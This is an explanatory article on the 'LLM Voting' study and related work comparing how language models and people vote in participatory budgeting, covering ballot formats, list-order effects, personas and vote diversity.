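# LLM Voting: AI and human choices compared in participatory budgeting

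## The human experiment and its simulation with language models

*LLM Voting* (2024), by Joshua C. Yang, Damian Dailisan, Marcin Korecki, Carina I. Hausladen and Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich, compares how people and large language models (LLMs) vote on the same city budget projects. LLMs are the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper first appeared on arXiv in January 2024, and the final version was published that October in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The models' votes tended to be more uniform than people's, and the models voted differently when the ballot format or the order of the projects changed. Giving the models a short description of a real participant's preferences brought their votes closer to people's, but differences remained.

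The study grew out of proposals for AI "digital twins", programs that would mirror a citizen's preferences and vote in the citizen's place. Yang and colleagues asked what biases such votes would carry and how to reduce them. They also asked whether the models' choices could become as varied as people's, and what trade-offs that would involve. They chose a budget vote over a candidate election because most commercial models are set up to stay neutral about politicians. In the first version of the paper, Yang, Korecki and colleagues (2024) warned that voting assistance from LLMs could bring "more homogenized collective outcomes". The final version adds a warning about biased assumptions.

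### Participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects to fund with a set part of a public budget. The practice began in Brazil in the 1980s with an emphasis on discussion among neighbours. Hundreds of cities now use it, and in most of them residents submit proposals and then vote on them.

A city that runs such a vote must choose a ballot format and an aggregation rule. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) compares these to the front end and back end of software. The ballot format sets how voters state their preferences. Warsaw lets people approve up to 15 projects, Gdańsk has given them five points to distribute, and Kraków has asked them to rank three. The aggregation rule turns the ballots into a list of funded projects.

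Most cities use what computer scientists call the greedy rule, which funds projects in order of total votes and skips any that no longer fit the budget. Suppose a city has 100 Swiss francs and the four most popular projects, in order, cost 20, 30, 60 and 20. The city funds the first two, which leaves 50 francs. The third costs too much, so the city skips it and funds the fourth.

The usual complaint about the greedy rule is that one large group of like-minded voters can take the whole budget. The method of equal shares is an attempt to prevent this. Each voter gets an equal part of the budget, and a project wins only if its supporters can jointly pay for it. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, an online guide, works through a case with €1,100 and 11 voters:

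| Project | Cost | Votes | Greedy rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike path | €700 | 7 | funded | funded |
| Outdoor gym | €400 | 6 | funded | not funded |
| Park | €250 | 5 | not funded | not funded |
| Playground | €200 | 4 | not funded | funded |
| Children's library | €100 | 3 | not funded | funded |

Under the greedy rule, the bike path and the gym use up the money. The gym's six supporters are all among the seven who voted for the bike path, so the other four voters get nothing. Under equal shares, each voter starts with €100. The seven supporters of the bike path pay €100 each and have nothing left, which rules out the gym. The park costs €250, but its supporters have only €200 left between them, so it isn't funded either. The four supporters of the playground pay €50 each, and three of them then pay €33.33 each for the library. Every voter now supports at least one funded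 project. The method leaves €100 unspent. In practice, organisers usually start from somewhat larger notional shares so that less money is left over.

In 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau used the method of equal shares to allocate CHF 50,000 and funded 17 of 33 proposals. The greedy rule would have funded seven.

### The vote of March 2023

The human ballots in *LLM Voting* come from an experiment described in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*. Yang and a partly different group of colleagues ran it online in March 2023 with 180 students of ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich. Only 16 had heard of participatory budgeting before. After a short tutorial, each student named the district of Zurich they felt most connected to and divided 100 points among transport, culture and nature according to how much they cared about each.

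They had to allocate CHF 60,000 among 24 projects, most of them adapted from a real programme that Zurich ran in 2022. The list had one project for each combination of four districts (north, south, east and west), three categories (the same three as in the survey) and two costs (CHF 5,000 and CHF 10,000). For example, the northern nature projects were planting workshops for CHF 5,000 and footpath gardens around train stations for CHF 10,000. Because the list is balanced, a voter's preference for one district, category or cost is easy to see in the totals. All 24 projects together would cost CHF 180,000, so the budget covers a third of the total cost, which is enough for six to twelve projects depending on how many of the cheaper ones win.

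Everyone voted six times on this list, each time with a different ballot format:

1. approve any number of projects
2. select exactly five
3. distribute five points
4. distribute ten points
5. rank five projects
6. distribute ten points among the five just ranked

All 180 students filled in the six ballots in the same sequence and saw the projects in the same order on the screen. The researchers chose this fixed design to spare people effort and confusion, and they acknowledge that it may have introduced some bias. It also means that one person's six ballots are not independent measures of their preferences. A student whom the paper presents as typical selected five projects on the second ballot, spread ten points over the same five on the fourth, and ranked the same five on the fifth. Either stable preferences or a good memory of the earlier ballots would produce this pattern.

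Each student could also earn up to CHF 20 on top of a participation fee, and the sum rose with the amount of budget that went to the projects they had chosen. A winning project at CHF 10,000 therefore counted for twice as much as one at CHF 5,000, so a student who cared only about the payment would have backed expensive projects with a good chance of winning. Yang and colleagues saw no systematically higher vote counts for expensive projects, and the students rated cost and the likelihood of winning as minor reasons for their choices. The incentive still complicates any comparison with voters who had none.

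### From survey answers to simulated voters

The researchers simulated voters with two models from 2023. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo because it was widely used, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 because its openly available weights let others repeat the work. In each condition they ran a model 180 times, with each run simulating one voter, to match the 180 students.

In each run, the researchers told the model to vote as a university student in Zurich on how to allocate CHF 60,000 to city projects, and to think about what it would personally like to see funded. They then gave it the table of 24 projects that the students had seen, which listed each project's number, name, district, category and cost. The prompt ended with a request to pick projects by number and a sentence or two on the ballot format. In some conditions, the researchers used chain-of-thought prompting,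 having the model write out how its interests might influence its decisions before it voted. A small program extracted the project numbers from the model's reply.

Yang and colleagues used four of the six formats: approval of any number of projects, approval of exactly five (5-approval), cumulative voting with ten points, and a ranking of five. They used 5-approval as the baseline because it is simple, is common in real cities, and gives every voter the same number of choices.

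The models' voting instructions differ slightly from the students', although the paper describes them as the same. The students' ranking screen explained that the first choice would get five points, the second four and so on, but the models' instructions leave this out. The students distributed their points with sliders that enforced a total of ten, while the models were only asked in writing to keep to that total. The prompt also doesn't mention the bonus or include the voter's earlier ballots.

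With this basic prompt, all 180 runs start from the same text, so the runs, unlike the students, differ only because a language model picks its words partly at random. The model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, s. The token's probability is exp(s/t) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where t is the temperature. When t is near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. As t rises, it picks lower-scoring tokens more often. ChatGPT's default temperature is 1, and the researchers tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5.

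The other source of variety was personas, short descriptions of individual students' stated preferences that the researchers placed at the start of the prompt. They left out personal data such as age or origin to avoid stereotypes and protect privacy. They described a score above 50 out of 100 points as "a strong preference" and a score between 33 and 50 as a preference, and they omitted anything lower. In the paper's example, a student had given 60 points to transport, 30 to nature and 10 to culture. The persona describes "a university student from Nord district in Zurich" with a strong preference for transport, who finds the district moderately important, the category very important and the cost not important at all.

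The persona omits some information from the survey. This student cared three times as much about nature as about culture, but the persona would read the same if the reverse were true. The survey had asked which district people felt connected to, not which one they were from.

The timing of the questions matters more. Students gave their district and category preferences before they voted, but they rated the importance of district, category and cost afterwards, when asked how they had just decided. Each persona therefore includes the student's own account of the vote that the model is supposed to reproduce. An AI assistant that voted before its user did would not have that account, so the persona results may somewhat overstate how well such an assistant would do.

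### What counts as a collective outcome

The researchers combined the ballots by adding up each project's votes or points. In the ranked format, a first place was worth five points, a second place four, and so on down to one. They rescaled the cumulative ballots so that every voter had equal weight. The "collective outcome" in *LLM Voting* is the list of 24 projects ranked by these totals. The paper does not report which projects the simulated voters would have funded with CHF 60,000.

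Reordering the ten least popular projects changes the ranking but may not change which projects are funded, while a single swap near the point where the money runs out can. Under the greedy rule, the projects' costs and the order of their vote totals would be enough to work out the winners. Equal shares requires the individual ballots, because the result depends on which voters support which projects together. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* computes the funded sets for the students' ballots under both rules.

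### Two measures, and what chance alone would give

Yang and colleagues compare collective rankings with Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of projects, of which 24 projects make 276. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same project ahead, and disagrees if they do not. With no ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / 276.

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A tau of 0.5 means that three quarters of the pairs (207) are in the same order.

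The tau between two unrelated rankings is zero on average but varies by chance. Its variance for n items is 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)), according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*. For n = 24 this is 106/4968, or about 0.0213, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.146. About 95% of unrelated rankings fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, so a tau between roughly −0.29 and 0.29 cannot be distinguished from no relation. More voters would not narrow that range, because n is the number of projects, which stays at 24 however many people vote.

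LLM Voting compares individual ballots using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of projects two ballots share divided by the number that appear on at least one of them. Two 5-approval ballots that share one project include nine different projects, so their similarity is 1/9, or 0.11. If they share two projects, it is 2/8, and if they share three, it is 3/7.

Individual votes also overlap by chance. If two voters each pick five of the 24 projects at random, they share 5 × 5/24 = 1.04 projects on average. By the formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hypergeometric distribution*, the chance is 27% that they share no project, 46% that they share one, 23% two, 4% three, and about 0.2% more than three. Weighting the similarity scores by these chances gives a mean of 0.126. The average over 180 independent pairs of random ballots would usually fall within 0.016 of that mean, so a study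 of this size can detect quite small departures from chance in individual votes, but not in the collective ranking.

Blind choice is easy to beat, however. A program that always picked the five projects most popular among the students would beat it without using any information about the individual student.

The Jaccard distance is one minus the Jaccard similarity, and its average over pairs of voters in a group measures how diverse their votes are. The average is 0 if all 180 voters cast the same ballot and about 0.87 if they all choose at random, so high diversity alone doesn't show that a model votes like people.

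## How ballot format and list order changed the votes

The students approved an average of 10.6 of the 24 projects when they could approve any number. Their ballots ranged from two projects to all 24, and the most common number was eight, chosen by only 20 of the 180 students. The models approved fewer projects and varied less. LLaMA-2 most often approved about seven projects, and GPT-4's ballots clustered more tightly around a median of five.

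The wording of the instructions may account for part of this gap. The students read on their screen that their vote would be valid whether they chose many projects or few, while the models were told only that they could select all the projects they approved of.

On the cumulative ballot, GPT-4 always gave out exactly ten points. LLaMA-2 often gave out more, which the students' sliders prevented them from doing. One LLaMA-2 reply that Yang and colleagues printed in an earlier version of the paper describes a distribution of ten points, but the amounts it lists add up to 14.

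### Agreement between formats

Yang and colleagues measured consistency by making one collective ranking per format for each group and comparing the rankings. The average tau was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. If the rankings had no ties, changing the format reversed the order of, on average, about 26 of the 276 project pairs for the students, 40 for GPT-4 and 76 for LLaMA-2.

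The students' ranked ballots agreed best with their ballots in the other formats, while GPT-4's cumulative ballots agreed best with its other ballots. LLaMA-2's ranked ballots agreed least with its other ballots. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that cumulative voting might suit AI agents better than ranking.

That suggestion rests mainly on GPT-4's results, since LLaMA-2 had trouble making its points add up to ten. Agreement between formats is also a weak reason to prefer one of them, because a program that backed the same bicycle project on every ballot would be consistent even if its user wanted something else.

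LLaMA-2's poor result on ranked ballots may be partly due to the researchers' program misreading its replies. The program looked for a hash sign followed by a project number. In one printed example, the model first lists its five choices as #1 to #5, although four of them have other numbers on the project list. Its #2 is an open-air bathing spot, which is project 7 on the list, so the program could have counted a vote for project 2, a set of footpath gardens. Another printed ranking uses the correct numbers, so the problem did not affect every ballot. The paper doesn't say how common it was or whether anyone corrected it.

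The ballot format only modestly affected which projects would win among the students. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang and colleagues compared the winners under all six formats the students used, at budgets from CHF 10,000 to CHF 50,000. Switching formats changed the result for 1.69 projects on average under the greedy rule and for 1.13 under equal shares. Approval of any number of projects spread the votes more evenly than the other formats did, so the strongest projects stood out less.

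Ballot format can affect people's votes more when the formats impose different limits. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) studied real votes on Stanford University's participatory budgeting platform, where some residents filled in a second ballot in another format after their official one. One format was the knapsack ballot, which lets voters choose any number of projects as long as the total cost stays within the budget. In most of the elections, voters chose significantly more expensive projects when they could approve a set number than when they had to stay within the budget. None of the four formats in *LLM Voting* limits the total cost, so the students' 0.81 comes from a fairly narrow range of ballots.

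### Repeat voters and fresh runs

The students had an advantage in this comparison because they could remember their earlier ballots. When they selected five projects and later ranked five, 41% chose the same five, and 77% changed at most one. They also had the most practice by the time they ranked projects, because ranking came after the other three formats in the comparison.

The simulated voters almost certainly had no memory of their earlier ballots, since the prompt left those out and the paper never mentions memory. The sample replies fit this reading. The run labelled GPT-4 agent 0 approved four bicycle projects, but its ranked ballot includes none of them and begins with car-free Sunday festivals and a cooking workshop with children. "Agent 0" seems to be only a label for separate, unconnected runs, so this mismatch is less odd than it would be from a student.

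Memory is only part of the students' advantage, because the same 180 students also voted in every format. If they included many keen cyclists, for example, those cyclists would have pushed each ranking in the same direction. The models' rankings came from a new batch of runs for each format, and chance differences between batches lower the agreement even if the format has no effect.

In the temperature experiment, both models' rankings at temperature 1 agreed with those at 0.5 and 1.5 at a tau above 0.8. This suggests, roughly, that two batches of GPT-4 votes can fall well short of perfect agreement even in the same format, so GPT-4's tau of 0.71 across formats may not be far below the same-format level. LLaMA-2's 0.45 is too low to be explained by variation between batches, although misread rankings may have contributed.

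A different imbalance favoured GPT-4. Its unrestricted ballots had a median of five approvals, so they were already close to 5-approval ballots. The students went from about ten projects to five, so the change of format was bigger for them.

The results show that the students' collective ranking was stable and LLaMA-2's was not, but they don't establish that people are more consistent than GPT-4. A fairer test could split the existing students at random, take the 5-approval ballots from one half and the ranked ballots from the other, and compare the two rankings with those from equally small batches of model runs. Researchers could instead show each simulated voter its own earlier ballots.

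### Reversing the list and the numbers

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the presentation of the list affected the models' 5-approval votes. They used three versions:

1. the original list, from project 1 to project 24
2. the same list in reverse order
3. the original order with the ID numbers reversed, so that the first project became number 24

The third version was meant to separate the effect of a project's place in the list from the effect of its number.

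Reversing the list changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that the original was effectively no help in predicting the new one. The tau between the two rankings was −0.2, which means that only about 110 of the 276 pairs of projects stayed in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would share 138 on average, and −0.2 is within the range expected by chance. Reversing the numbers changed the ranking less, and two of LLaMA-2's top three projects stayed at the top.

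GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. Its ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but renumbering the projects changed it noticeably and moved up some of its least popular projects.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4 chose partly by list number. It tended to answer the 5-approval question with only a list of project numbers. In the original list, numbers 5, 11, 17 and 23 are all bicycle projects, which GPT-4 favoured. In the reversed list, they are four nature projects, all of which GPT-4 had originally supported less than the students did. If GPT-4 habitually wrote those four numbers, the reversal would have increased the votes for these nature projects. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

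The new list order, rather than random variation between batches, probably caused LLaMA-2's reshuffle. Its rankings at neighbouring temperatures had correlations above 0.8, even though each came from 180 new runs. When the list order changed, the correlation fell to −0.2.

The shift in votes appears only in the totals. Successive versions of the paper print two different 5-approval ballots from LLaMA-2, with no project in common. One supports bicycle repair workshops because students have tight budgets, and the other supports night buses because students stay out late studying or socialising. Both sound like ballots a sensible student might cast. The prompt contains so little information about the voter that there is a believable reason for almost any five projects, so a reader who checked the ballots one by one would find nothing wrong.

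### Why no primacy effect appeared

Yang and colleagues expected to find a primacy effect, a tendency to favour the options at the top of a list, because earlier research had found one in ChatGPT. They tested for it by correlating each project's ID number, which stood for its place in the list, with its place in the collective ranking. None of the correlations was statistically significant. They ranged from −0.09 to 0.01 for GPT-4, and from −0.09 on the original list to 0.33 on the reversed one for LLaMA-2.

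However, with only 24 projects, the test could easily miss a real correlation. A correlation must be above about 0.40 or below about -0.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.33, the test would detect it only about a third of the time.

A linear correlation also detects only a steady rise or fall along the list. If a model favoured both ends over the middle, or a few particular places, the correlation could still be near zero. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) gives a small example from a study in which language models ranked answers from five other models. Across 15,000 rankings, the correlation between an answer's position and its final rank was 0.047, but the chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on the position. Without position bias, each position would have about a 20% chance.

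Another problem is that Yang and colleagues sorted the Zurich list by district and then by category, so every block of six has two nature projects, then two culture projects, then two transport projects. A model that tends to choose transport projects will therefore spread its votes along the whole list, which keeps the correlation low and can hide a mild preference for early positions.

The reversed list could help separate the effect of a project's position from that of its appeal. A project listed third from the top in one order is third from the bottom in the other, so comparing its votes in the two positions would cancel out its own appeal. If there were a primacy effect, projects that moved up would gain votes on average. The paper's correlations do not make this comparison because they treat each list separately.

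Order can affect a model's choices even when there is no general primacy effect. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found something similar in a decision model called JEV, which chose between pairs of statements. When the researchers repeated identical requests, JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. When they swapped the two statements, it changed its choice in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. The direction of the effect depended on the question. JEV leaned towards the second statement in the first study and had almost no overall lean in the other.

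### Order effects in people and newer models

All the students saw the projects in the same order, so the experiment did not test how order affects human votes, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their data show that LLaMA-2 was highly sensitive to order, but not whether it was more sensitive than people.

People respond to order in other elections. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) examined more than 29,000 local elections in California in which officials had randomly ordered the candidates. Candidates listed first received more votes. Voters in a local election may know little about the candidates, whereas the students had time to study a table of projects, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

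*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) directly compared people and language models choosing independently from randomly ordered lists. Most of the models showed little position bias, and the people showed more. This is better evidence of how models compare with people than anything in the Zurich experiment, although the task was not a budget vote.

Newer models still have trouble with long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models questions with growing numbers of possible answers and spread the correct answers evenly over the list. As the lists grew, the models' choices shifted towards the beginning, especially among smaller models. The study also reversed the index numbers and concluded that the order of the options was the main cause. This shift resembles LLaMA-2's behaviour in Zurich more than GPT-4's. The results also suggest that a test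 with five projects could miss a bias that appears with 50.

A city can reduce the effect of list order, on average, by shuffling the list separately for each voter. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) explains that if voters in participatory budgeting judge later projects against the ones they saw first, a new order can change which projects they approve, and even reverse the collective result, without changing their underlying preferences. In each condition of the Zurich simulation, all 180 runs used the same list, so any bias from its order shifted every ballot in the same direction and could not average out.

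## How closely the simulated votes matched people's, and how varied they were

Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured cycling projects. An appendix to *LLM Voting* compares each model's votes with the students', project by project. GPT-4 gave the free bike-repair workshops 431% more votes than the students did, a bicycle trailer for public use 263% more, and two projects for bike lanes and paths 173% and 141% more. The only other projects that got more votes from GPT-4 than from the students were a car-free street and extra night buses. Car sharing and speed bumps, also transport projects, got fewer. Five projects got no votes in any of the 180 runs: a children's festival, a film session for children, a plant festival, gardens under city trees and a wetland learning garden.

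The paper's main text lists project 7 among the cycling projects that GPT-4 favoured, but project 7 is the open-air bathing spot, and GPT-4 gave it about half as many votes as the students did.

Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's votes reflect a stereotype. The basic prompt describes the voter only as a university student in Zurich, and GPT-4 may have filled in other details about the voter. One of its replies printed in the paper begins "As a university student" and goes on to praise a bike-friendly city, which fits this explanation.

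LLaMA-2 favoured children's projects, giving the children's festival 978% more votes than the students did and the film session 625% more. These percentages are so large partly because few students chose the projects. Each project could get at most 180 votes, so no more than 16 students can have chosen the festival. LLaMA-2's ranking also changed almost completely when the researchers reversed the list, so it may have favoured children's projects because of their position in the original list.

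The paper averages these gaps over all 24 projects and gets 101.9% for GPT-4 and 141.9% for LLaMA-2. A few unpopular projects inflate both averages, which fall to about 80% and 82% without each model's two largest gaps. The models differ much more clearly in how well their collective rankings matched the students' ranking, with a tau of 0.39 for GPT-4 and −0.04 for LLaMA-2.

### Cheap projects or cycling projects?

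Yang and colleagues suggest that language models could help people pay more attention to costs, because the models chose cheap projects more often than the students did. The comparison has several problems.

One difference is that the students got a bonus for backing expensive winners, which the models' prompt left out. The bonus may have had little effect, though, since expensive projects did not systematically get more votes. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang and colleagues calculated that with the 5-approval ballots and a budget of CHF 90,000, the greedy rule would have funded seven expensive projects and four cheap ones, at most a mild lean towards expensive projects.

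GPT-4's apparent preference for cheap projects also looks like a side effect of its preference for bicycle projects, all four of which cost CHF 5,000. GPT-4 gave each of the other eight cheap projects fewer votes than the students did, and four of those eight got none. A model choosing projects for their low cost would probably have voted for some of those four.

LLaMA-2's lean toward cheap projects was broader. It gave more votes than the students to eight of the 12 cheap projects and to only two of the 12 expensive ones. But the list puts the cheap project of each pair first, so odd-numbered projects cost CHF 5,000 and even-numbered ones CHF 10,000. A model that tended to take the first of two similar options would also pick more cheap projects. The reversed list, which puts the expensive project first, could separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report how much LLaMA-2 spent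 on it.

Even a real preference for cheaper projects would be of limited use to a city. The project table didn't show how many people each project would benefit, so the cheaper project wasn't necessarily better value.

### What the personas changed

Personas made both models' votes more similar to the students'. The table below compares the models' 5-approval ballots with the students', with random ballots and the students' own second choices as benchmarks. The numbers of shared projects are approximate because they come from average similarities.

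| Ballots | Individual similarity | Shared projects out of five | Collective tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0 on average |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.14 | 1.2 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.21 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 with personas | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.54 |
| The same student again | 0.65 to 0.75 | 3.5 to 4.2 | – |

The last row comes from the students' 5-approval and ranked ballots. Of the 180 students, 73 chose the same five projects both times, which is a similarity of 1, and 66 changed one project, which is a similarity of 4/6. The other 41 changed at least two. The average is therefore between (73 + 44)/180 = 0.65, if those 41 changed all five projects, and 0.75, if they changed only two.

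By this measure, GPT-4 got about a third of the way from random voting to a student's agreement with themselves when it had personas, and about a tenth of the way without them. The students could remember their first ballot, so their self-agreement is a generous upper limit. A friend or relative voting on a student's behalf would be a fairer comparison, but nobody tested this.

Personas clearly improved the collective ranking only for GPT-4, which put about 21 more pairs of projects in the same order as the students did. LLaMA-2's tau of 0.12 is still well within the range expected by chance for unrelated rankings. Its individual votes did improve, which is possible because a persona can indicate that a voter likes culture without indicating which cultural projects are popular.

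Some of GPT-4's improvement in matching individual students' votes may not depend on which student the persona describes. Personas made its votes less concentrated on cycling projects, which would bring them closer to almost any student's ballot. The paper doesn't report a check for this, such as comparing each simulated ballot with a randomly chosen student's. If the similarity stayed near 0.30, the personas would have made GPT-4 better at imitating students in general but still poor at predicting a particular student's votes.

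### Taking the persona too literally

The students gave nearly half of their votes to their own district, and nearly half to their favourite category. Random voting would give 25% and 33%, respectively. With personas, GPT-4 gave larger shares than the students did to both.

Two printed ballots show the pattern. For a persona from the northern district with a strong preference for transport, GPT-4 chose five transport projects. Another persona came from the west, strongly preferred culture, and found both district and category very important. For that persona, GPT-4 chose five of the six western projects, including bird houses and the wetland garden, and none of the six cultural projects in other districts.

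Yang and colleagues interpret the students' broader choices as a sign that people also vote for the good of others. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the votes, because students could have had selfish reasons for the same choices. A student who feels connected to the north may still swim in the south and want a project there. A student who gave 60 points to transport and 30 to nature would have selfish reasons to support a nature project, but the persona given to GPT-4 omits the 30 points and so exaggerates how one-sided the student was. Giving the model the actual points would show how much of the difference in breadth comes from the persona's wording.

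Later models have made similar mistakes with different personas. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict votes in the 2024 US presidential election. With the most successful type of persona, the model predicted the winner correctly in eight of nine states. But in California, 98.2% of the personas voted Democratic and none voted Republican, while the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. Although the model got the winner right there, it left out a minority that might have been entitled to some of the money in a budget vote.

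### Reasons before the vote

Chain-of-thought prompting did not bring the votes closer to the students'. GPT-4's individual similarity stayed the same (p = 0.99). LLaMA-2's fell from 0.21 to 0.19, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The collective rankings hardly changed either.

The models wrote their reasoning before they saw the list of projects. Yang and colleagues chose this order so that a model couldn't pick its projects first and then invent reasons for them, but it also kept the model from comparing projects while it reasoned. The reasoning in the printed examples mostly restates the persona at greater length, so it is not surprising that the votes stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model weighed the projects one by one. Both models also predate the systems that companies now train to reason at length before answering.

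Yang and colleagues still think the reasoning is useful for explaining the vote, because a voter can read why the model preferred bike lanes.

However, a readable explanation may be wrong. After choosing five transport projects for the northern persona, GPT-4 wrote that four of them were in the north. Only two were, and the south, east and west had one each. A user who didn't know Zurich well might trust the summary and think the ballot included twice as many projects in their district as it did.

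An explanation can also describe the projects accurately but leave out what caused the choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. List order and project numbers changed the models' votes, but none of the printed explanations mentions either. To test faithfulness, researchers could remove a stated reason from the persona and see whether the vote changes. For example, if the stated reason for choosing a project is that it is in the north, moving the voter to the south should affect the vote.

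### Randomness and diversity

Raising the temperature also made the votes more varied. At the usual setting of 1.0, the average Jaccard distance between two of GPT-4's ballots was 0.44, so they shared about 3.6 of their five projects. At 1.5, the distance was 0.67, and they shared about 2.5. Agreement with the students' collective ranking barely fell, from a tau of 0.39 to 0.37. This difference amounts to about three of the 276 pairs of projects and could easily be chance.

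Yang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between diversity and accuracy. They say in their results that a temperature of 1.5 seems to balance the two, but they conclude that no temperature achieved both. At 2.0, the models chose from a wider range of projects and became less predictable. At zero, LLaMA-2 cast the same ballot every time, while GPT-4's ballots still varied a little, perhaps because of how OpenAI's software handles that setting.

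It makes sense that the collective ranking persisted despite the extra randomness. Suppose a model picks bike lanes in 80% of runs and car sharing in 10%. A higher temperature might change those rates to 60% and 15%. The ballots would differ more, but bike lanes would still get more votes than car sharing.

This kind of diversity has little to do with differences between voters. The runs in the temperature experiment had no personas, so a run that happened to choose a garden didn't represent someone who wanted one. This matters most under the method of equal shares, where a quarter of residents who mainly want parks can pay for one together because their ballots overlap. Random variation makes ballots differ without creating minorities with shared preferences for the method to protect.

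A piece of mathematics that Lin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdLLM*, use to analyse simulated crowds makes the point more exactly. For numerical answers such as ratings,

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − average squared distance of members from the group's average.

The last term, the group's diversity, reduces the group's error only if the members' average error doesn't rise by as much. Suppose people's average rating of a park is 6 and three simulated voters all rate it 4. The group's squared error is 4, and its diversity is 0. If randomness changes the ratings to 3, 4 and 5, diversity rises to 0.67, but the members' average squared error also rises, from 4 to 4.67, so the group's squared error is still 4. Diversity helps when members are wrong in different directions, for example because some know what cyclists want and others know what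 parents want.

Other researchers treat the variation between runs as noise to remove. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a method that can query the model several times for each voter and use the majority answer as that voter's vote. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compared two ways of predicting how a demographic group would answer a survey. Asking the model to state the percentage who would choose each answer worked consistently better than having each persona choose one answer and counting the votes. Using more than about 30 personas per group brought little further improvement.

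Asking for percentages may therefore be the better method for a city that only wants a forecast. But it doesn't produce individual ballots, so it can't replace a voter or provide the ballots that the method of equal shares needs.

### CrowdLLM: learning the variety from human votes

Lin and colleagues tried to solve the diversity problem by training on the Zurich votes themselves. Their system, also called CrowdLLM, uses Google's Gemma 3-12B, a small open-weight model. It makes a vote in three steps:

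1. Gemma answers the question eight times, and the system combines the answers into one reference decision that all simulated voters share.
2. A small neural network, the belief generator, takes a voter's profile and the description of the problem and produces a random adjustment. The profile determines which adjustments are likely, so two voters with different preferences tend to get different ones.
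3. A "blender" adds the adjustment to the reference decision, along with some noise, to produce the voter's choice.

Gemma doesn't change during training. The belief generator learns from real ballots, and training penalises it when a simulated voter votes differently from the person with the same profile. The variety in the simulated votes therefore comes mainly from human data, whereas a persona prompt relies on what the language model already associates with a description.

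For the Zurich experiment, Lin and colleagues used 80% of the 180 five-project ballots for training and the other 36 for testing. They compared the number of simulated votes for each project with the number of student votes, which averaged 7.5 per project.

| Method | Average error in votes per project |
|---|---|
| Gemma, basic prompt | 11.92 |
| Generative network without Gemma | 11.67 |
| Gemma, combining several answers | 11.42 |
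| Gemma with personas | 10.00 |
| Random ballots | 5.00 |
| CrowdLLM | 4.00 |

Random ballots beat every method except CrowdLLM. This result overstates how badly Gemma did, because the measure heavily penalises a lack of variety. Gemma's score of 11.92 is exactly what 36 identical ballots would get if the students in the test group had given the five chosen projects 37 votes in total. The paper's other scores for the basic prompt also fit this explanation. Five projects picked at random would have about 37.5 votes, so Gemma's choices were about as popular as a random selection, and the error was large because all 36 simulated voters apparently chose the same five.

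CrowdLLM's advantage is also smaller when it is compared with simpler methods. If the basic prompt did produce 36 identical ballots, its scores imply that the students' totals had a standard deviation of about 4.7 votes. A program that predicted 7.5 votes for every project would then have a root-mean-square error (a measure that gives large errors more weight) of about 4.7, compared with CrowdLLM's 5.02. CrowdLLM did imitate how unevenly the students spread their votes, which a flat prediction can't do, but it was not clearly better at identifying the popular projects.

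A city with the training ballots could also use their vote shares to predict how the remaining people would vote. If 20% of the 144 training voters chose a project, the city would predict that 20% of the other 36 would choose it too. Assuming a random split, sampling error would put this prediction off by roughly two votes per project, about half of CrowdLLM's error. Lin and colleagues don't include this comparison.

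The test also had only 36 voters, so a few people's tastes can noticeably change the totals, and the paper gives no margin of error for these scores. The training and test voters chose from the same 24 projects, so the result doesn't show whether CrowdLLM could predict votes on a new list, for which a city would have no old ballots to count.

### Differences between models

The model also affects how concentrated the votes are. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulated a referendum on public transport in Chicago with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 77 simulated voters represented one area of the city and ranked five of 27 policies, which combined different bus fares, sales taxes and charges for drivers.

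Yan and colleagues measured the spread of the votes with entropy, which is higher when votes are more evenly divided. GPT-4o scored 2.739, equivalent to votes spread evenly over 6.7 policies, and Claude scored 4.022, equivalent to 16.2 policies. The lowest possible equivalent is 5, because every voter had to name five policies, so the 77 areas GPT-4o simulated voted almost alike. When the researchers replaced the areas with generic average residents, GPT-4o's equivalent fell only to about 6.1 policies.

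The difference affected which policy won. The same policy won all ten rounds with GPT-4o. With Claude, it won four rounds and a policy with a lower sales tax won six.

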